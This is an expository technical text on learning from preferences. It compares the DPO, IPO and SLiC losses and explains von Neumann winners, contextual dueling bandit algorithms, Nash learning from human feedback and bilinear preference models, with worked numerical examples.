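In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) study DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, without relying on the Gibbs equation. They find that the quality of the learned policy depends on the choice of loss, as well as on the data's coverage and the policy used to normalise the likelihoods.

The loss matters partly because its curvature determines how heavily it penalises an error in an implicit reward gap z. Raheja and Pochhi list the losses as −log σ(z) for DPO, (z − 1)² for IPO and max(0, 1 − z) for SLiC.

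The curvature of DPO's loss at a reward gap of z is σ′(z), which is 0.25 at a gap of 0 but only 0.007 at a gap of 5. Overestimating the gap by 1 therefore adds 0.12 to the average loss when the true gap is 0, but only 0.0025 when it is 5. When the policy class can't fit every pair, DPO gives up accuracy on pairs with a clear winner to fit the close ones. When one response wins all its comparisons with another, DPO pushes the losing response's probability towards zero, whatever β is.

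IPO's loss has the same curvature everywhere, and its target gap for a response that wins with probability p is 2p − 1, which is 1 for a response that always wins. These targets conflict with the Bradley–Terry model unless the gaps are small. If three responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the targets for the two neighbouring pairs are 0.46 each, but the target for the outer pair is 0.76 rather than their sum, 0.92. No implicit reward can meet all three targets, even if the policy class contains every distribution.

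SLiC's loss is two straight lines, with no curvature except at the corner where they meet. A gap of 1 minimises the expected loss for any response that wins more than half the time, whether its win rate is 51% or 99%.

A loss with constant curvature doesn't make up for a policy class that is too small. In the bandit test with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3, IPO changed the policy less than DPO did, but it still made the best response the least likely.

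## Learning from preferences without assuming a reward

A learner that models win probabilities directly can represent preferences that form a cycle, but it has no score to maximise, so it needs another definition of the best choice. One definition from game theory guarantees that a best choice exists, provided the learner may choose at random.

### The von Neumann winner

Suppose annotators prefer response a to b 90% of the time, b to c 60% of the time, and c to a 70% of the time. A model that always gives the same response loses most of its comparisons with one of the others. A von Neumann winner avoids this by mixing responses. It is a probability distribution w over responses that wins at least half the time, on average, against every response. Write m(y, y') for the margin of y over y', which is how often y wins minus how often it loses. The three margins here are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. The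 condition on w is

Σ_y w(y) m(y, y') ≥ 0 for every response y'.

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) and proved that one always exists. Suppose two players each pick a response, y for the first and y' for the second, and the second player pays the first m(y, y'), the margin of y over y'. Let v be the highest average payment that the first player can guarantee by choosing at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the second player can hold the average payment down to v but no lower, so the second player's best guaranteed income is −v. But the game is symmetric, because m(y', y) = −m(y, y'), so the second player's best guarantee must also be v. Hence v = −v = 0, and any strategy that guarantees the first player an average payment of at least 0 is a von Neumann winner.

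For a cycle of three responses, the mixture gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. In the example, the probabilities of a, b and c are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The mixture wins against b with probability 0.9 × 1/7 + 0.5 × 2/7 + 0.4 × 4/7 = 0.5, so it ties with b, as it does with a and c. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank a first, because a has the highest average win rate (60%, against 55% for c and 35% for b), but a policy that always gave a would lose to c 70% of the time.

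If one response beats every other, the von Neumann winner gives it probability 1. Adding exact copies of a response splits its probability among them and leaves the other responses' probabilities unchanged, but it can change which response has the highest average win rate. Like a majority vote, the von Neumann winner ignores how strongly people feel, so in the Pell Grants example its response would always leave out the grants.

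### Competing with a class of policies

To handle contexts, Dudík and colleagues treat each policy in a class Π as a single option. In each round the learner sees a context, picks two actions a_t and b_t, and observes which one wins. Its regret is

Reg = max over π in Π of ½ Σ_t [ m_t(π(x_t), a_t) + m_t(π(x_t), b_t) ],

where m_t gives the margins in round t. This is an agnostic benchmark, and the analysis assumes nothing about the form of the preferences.

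The algorithm SparringEXP4.P runs two copies of Exp4.P, a bandit algorithm that competes with the best policy in a class even when an adversary sets the rewards. One copy picks a_t and the other picks b_t. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1. Each copy's total reward is at most R = 12√(KT log(|Π|/δ)) below what the best policy would have earned against the other copy's actions. Adding these two guarantees cancels the copies' own rewards, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. No policy's combined margin against the two copies can then exceed 2R, so the regret is at most R.

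With ten actions, a million rounds, a million policies and δ = 1%, R is about 165,000, or 0.165 per round, so no policy in Π would beat the learner's actions more than about 58% of the time.

SparringEXP4.P stores a weight for every policy, which is impossible for the huge policy classes used in practice. Dudík and colleagues give two other algorithms that use a cost-sensitive classification oracle. Both start by comparing random pairs of actions. They reweight the outcomes, as agnostic algorithms do with direct rewards, to estimate the margin between any two policies. They then solve the estimated game by calling the oracle repeatedly.

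These algorithms are efficient only in the sense that they run in polynomial time. Suppose the learner wants a mixture of policies that no policy in Π beats by a margin of more than 0.1. With the figures above and ignoring constants, it needs about 184,000 comparisons, and the faster algorithm makes about 180 billion oracle calls. The corresponding algorithm for direct rewards needed about 850 calls. Regret also grows faster, as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

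### Realizability for preference matrices

Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, get √T regret with an efficient algorithm by assuming a weaker form of realizability. They assume that the true function f* is in a class F, where each function maps a context to a K × K matrix of preference margins. These preferences may be cyclic, so they need not come from a reward.

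They also use a stricter benchmark, best-response regret:

BR-Reg = Σ_t max_a ½ E[ f*(x_t)(a, a_t) + f*(x_t)(a, b_t) ],

where the expectation is over the learner's random choice of a_t and b_t. The learner in effect faces an opponent who knows f* and the learner's probabilities, and who can pick a new action every round. The opponent must pick before seeing which actions the learner draws. Otherwise low regret would be impossible in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where some action always gains at least ½ against any pair the learner picks.

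Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, adapts SquareCB. In each round:

1. A regression oracle predicts the margin for every pair of actions.
2. The algorithm finds probabilities p such that 2/p(i) ≤ 5K + γL(i) for every action i, where L(i) is the predicted margin of a random draw from p over i.
3. It draws two actions independently from p, observes the winner and updates the oracle.

The second step resembles inverse gap weighting. An action predicted to tie with p must have a probability of at least 2/(5K), which is 0.133 with three actions, and an action that clearly loses may have less. The von Neumann winner in the example gives every response a probability of at least 0.143, so the learner can play it if the predictions are right.

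A minimax argument shows that suitable probabilities always exist. With these probabilities, the best-response regret in a round is at most 5K/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared prediction error, for any true matrix. As with SquareCB, the proof uses the assumption that f* is in F only to bound the total squared error. The final bound is √(5KT · Reg_Sq(T)), or about 37,000 for ten actions, a million rounds and a million candidate functions.

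If every function in F is wrong by up to ε, the argument used earlier for SquareCB shows that this error adds at most ε√(5K) to the loss per round. Saha and Krishnamurthy do not state this bound. With ten actions and ε = 0.05, it allows an extra loss of 0.35 per round in margin, equivalent to losing 68% of comparisons.

For linear classes, Saha and Krishnamurthy also describe an optimistic algorithm, borrowed from the theory of multi-player games, whose regret is of order d√T. It uses upper confidence bounds on the margins. These bounds no longer satisfy m(y', y) = −m(y, y'), so the game they define isn't zero-sum and its Nash equilibrium may be hard to compute. The algorithm therefore uses a weaker kind of equilibrium, which can be found by linear programming.

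### The barrier without realizability

When the learner observes rewards directly, *Taming the Monster* achieves √T regret with few oracle calls and without assuming realizability. Its analysis requires that after t rounds the learner can estimate every policy's regret to within a factor of two, plus an error of C/√t for some constant C. Saha and Krishnamurthy show that a learner that observes only comparisons cannot meet this requirement efficiently.

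In their example, action a always beats b and ties with c, while b beats c by a small margin ε. Always choosing c has a regret of ε per round, because b is its strongest opponent. Only comparisons of b with c reveal ε, and each one adds ½ to the regret because a always beats b. To meet the accuracy requirement after T rounds, the learner must distinguish ε = C/√T from ε = 8C/√T. This takes on the order of T/C² comparisons, so the regret is proportional to T.

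The example rules out a method of proof but not the result, since a learner that always chose a would have no regret without needing to know ε. Saha and Krishnamurthy call this a somewhat weak form of hardness. They conclude that an efficient agnostic algorithm with √T regret would probably need fundamentally new techniques, since the known algorithms for rewards all rely on estimates of this kind.

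### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. The policy then plays a game against a second policy π', with the objective

P(π beats π') − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

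The first policy maximises this and the second minimises it. The KL terms make the equilibrium unique, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it with an older concept from economics, the quantal response equilibrium. At the equilibrium, both players use the same policy π*, which is the best response to itself. It therefore has the Gibbs form, with a win rate in place of the reward:

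π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats π* | x)/β ) / Z(x).

For the cycle above and a uniform reference policy, π* assigns probabilities 0.28, 0.20 and 0.52 to a, b and c at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 the probabilities are 0.15, 0.27 and 0.58, close to those of the von Neumann winner.

In self-play, a policy trains against its current version, but it can circle the equilibrium without converging. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, instead trains the policy against a mixture of its current version and the reference policy, and they prove that it converges. After T steps, the divergence KL(π* ‖ π_T) is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The guarantee applies to the latest policy, so developers don't have to store and average past policies, which many algorithms for games require.

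The theorem assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response separately and knows the preference function exactly. If the preference model is learned, the model class must contain the true win probabilities. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) analyses this learning problem and, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), assumes that the preference function belongs to a finite class. The 2024 paper also justifies the KL penalty by noting that a learned preference model tends to be accurate only near its training data.

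Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend less than a reward model on which pairs annotators compare. This is right when the model class can represent every win probability, because the model then learns the correct probability for each pair in the data. But it learns nothing directly about pairs that never appear, and if the class is too small, the fit again depends on how often each pair appears.

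They also argue that the equilibrium responds more smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, three equally large groups of annotators produce a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each response one third of the time. If one group shrinks to 31.3% and the others grow to 34.3%, the probabilities become 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3%. By contrast, the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score switches abruptly when that group goes from slightly smaller than the others to slightly larger. This comparison leaves out the KL penalty in RLHF. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy for the fitted scores would give the three responses with probabilities 40%, 27% and 33%, which also change smoothly with the population.

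Maximising reward and winning comparisons can favour different policies even when the Bradley–Terry model is exact. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, scored 0, log 9 and log 2, and a policy class that must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. The policy with the highest expected reward in this class gives the first response with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, and earns 0.73. Always giving the third response earns 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons with the first policy. Which policy is better depends on whether the scores measure anything that developers value beyond winning.

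### What the summarisation experiment measured

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, all starting from the same fine-tuned model. Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, then compared the summaries. The table shows how often it preferred each model's summaries to those of a model trained with ordinary RLHF.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF model |
|---|---|
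| Current policy (self-play) | 48.9% |
| Mixture with weight 0.125 on the starting model | 59.8% |
| Mixture with weight 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Mixture with weight 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Mixture with weight 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Mixture with weight 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Mixture with weight 0.75 | 28.4% |
| Starting model | 14.8% |

All these models beat the starting model at least 94% of the time, including the one that did worst against RLHF. Training against a weak, fixed opponent therefore produced a policy that beat that opponent but did badly against stronger ones.

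The results are weak evidence about whether Nash learning is better than RLHF. Munos and colleagues warn against using them to compare the two methods, because the methods used different learned models and nobody tuned the settings for each one. The uneven results for weights between 0.125 and 0.375 may also be partly due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show a benefit from representing cycles, because the model trained with weight 0.125 beat every other model, so a single score per model could also have ranked it first.

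### Bilinear preferences

A general preference function has a separate value for every pair of responses. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, make the problem smaller by assuming that

P(y beats y' | x) = μ( φ(x, y)ᵀ Θ φ(x, y') ),

where φ lists d known features, μ is a known link function, and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. This last condition ensures that swapping the responses reverses the preference.

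Two features are enough to represent a cycle. For example, if the feature vectors of three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and the off-diagonal entries of Θ are 1.6 and −1.6, then under the logistic link each response beats the next 80% of the time. If one feature is constant, the model also includes every Bradley–Terry model with a linear score.

The main result bounds the learner's loss when it plays the equilibrium for an estimate of Θ. The loss in a round is the most by which any opponent can beat the learner's policy under the regularised objective. If the opponent copied the learner's policy, errors in Θ would cancel, because each pair would occur equally often in both orders. The first-order effect of an error e is therefore proportional to how far the best opponent's policy is from the learner's. The regulariser makes it costly for the opponent to move away,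 so a loss of X allows a distance of order √(X/β) at most. Leaving out constants, this gives

X ≤ e · √(X/β) + e², and so X is at most of order e²/β + e².

The dependence is quadratic, as it was for reward errors under the KL penalty, but here it holds for any strongly convex regulariser.

In the learning algorithm, one response in each comparison comes from the current equilibrium policy and the other from an exploration policy whose responses cover every direction in feature space. Only the first response counts towards regret, on the grounds that developers would deploy only the equilibrium policy. With the logistic link, the regret is of order

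(κ/β) · d⁴ · (log T)² / C_min,

where κ is again the largest inverse slope of the link and C_min measures how well the exploration policy covers the features. C_min is at most 1/d and κ is at least 4. Even with the best possible values of both, ten features and β = 1, the bound guarantees nothing for roughly the first 100 million comparisons, leaving out constants. An earlier bound by Wu and colleagues avoids the coverage assumption but contains a factor of e^(9/β), which is about 8,100 at β = 1 and 10³⁹ at β = 0.1.

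A second algorithm explores first and then commits to one policy. It exploits any low-rank structure in Θ, and its regret bound depends on the rank instead of containing d⁴. But the bound also contains 1/C_min², which is at least d². Lee and colleagues illustrate the regret bounds with numerical experiments that they call preliminary.

The model allows cyclic preferences, but it still assumes that the features and link function are correct and that some Θ reproduces every win probability. Hong and colleagues list this work among the KL-regularised analyses that rely on realizability, and their own bounds for misspecified models apply only to direct rewards.

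### Random answers, new alternatives and more data

Developers may not want a policy that randomises, since a patient who asks the same medical question twice shouldn't get conflicting advice. Language models usually sample their responses anyway, and KL-regularised RLHF also produces a random policy. But a developer who needs one fixed answer can choose the response whose worst defeat is smallest. In the example this is c, which loses to b 60% of the time, so giving up randomness lowers the guaranteed win rate from 50% to 40%. If the cycle comes from pooling people with different tastes, it would be better to include information about the user in the context.

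The von Neumann winner also depends on which alternatives are available. If a and b were the only responses in the example, it would always choose a, which beats b 90% of the time. Adding c cuts the probability of a to 14% and raises that of b from zero to 29%. b becomes twice as likely as a, although nobody's opinion of the two has changed, because b beats c. Adding a response can also change a Bradley–Terry ranking. For a language model, the alternatives are all the responses that the policy class can produce, and nobody can check the equilibrium against all of them.

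The objection about data is partly right. With 100 features, one of them constant, a linear score has 99 unknown weights, while an unrestricted Θ has 4,950. If Θ has rank 2, the number falls to 197. MinMaxDB has a similar problem. With K actions, a single context and an F that contains every possible matrix, its regret is of order √(K³T), which is K times the optimal rate.

A learner can find a good mixture without estimating every margin accurately. Sparring algorithms concentrate on the pairs that matter for the equilibrium, which lets them reach the optimal rate of √(KT) for a single context. This matches the rate for direct rewards up to logarithmic factors. A preference model takes more computation to use than a reward model, because comparing every pair of 16 responses takes 120 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 16. If cycles affect only a few prompts, a developer may reasonably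 prefer a reward model with a small, known bias.
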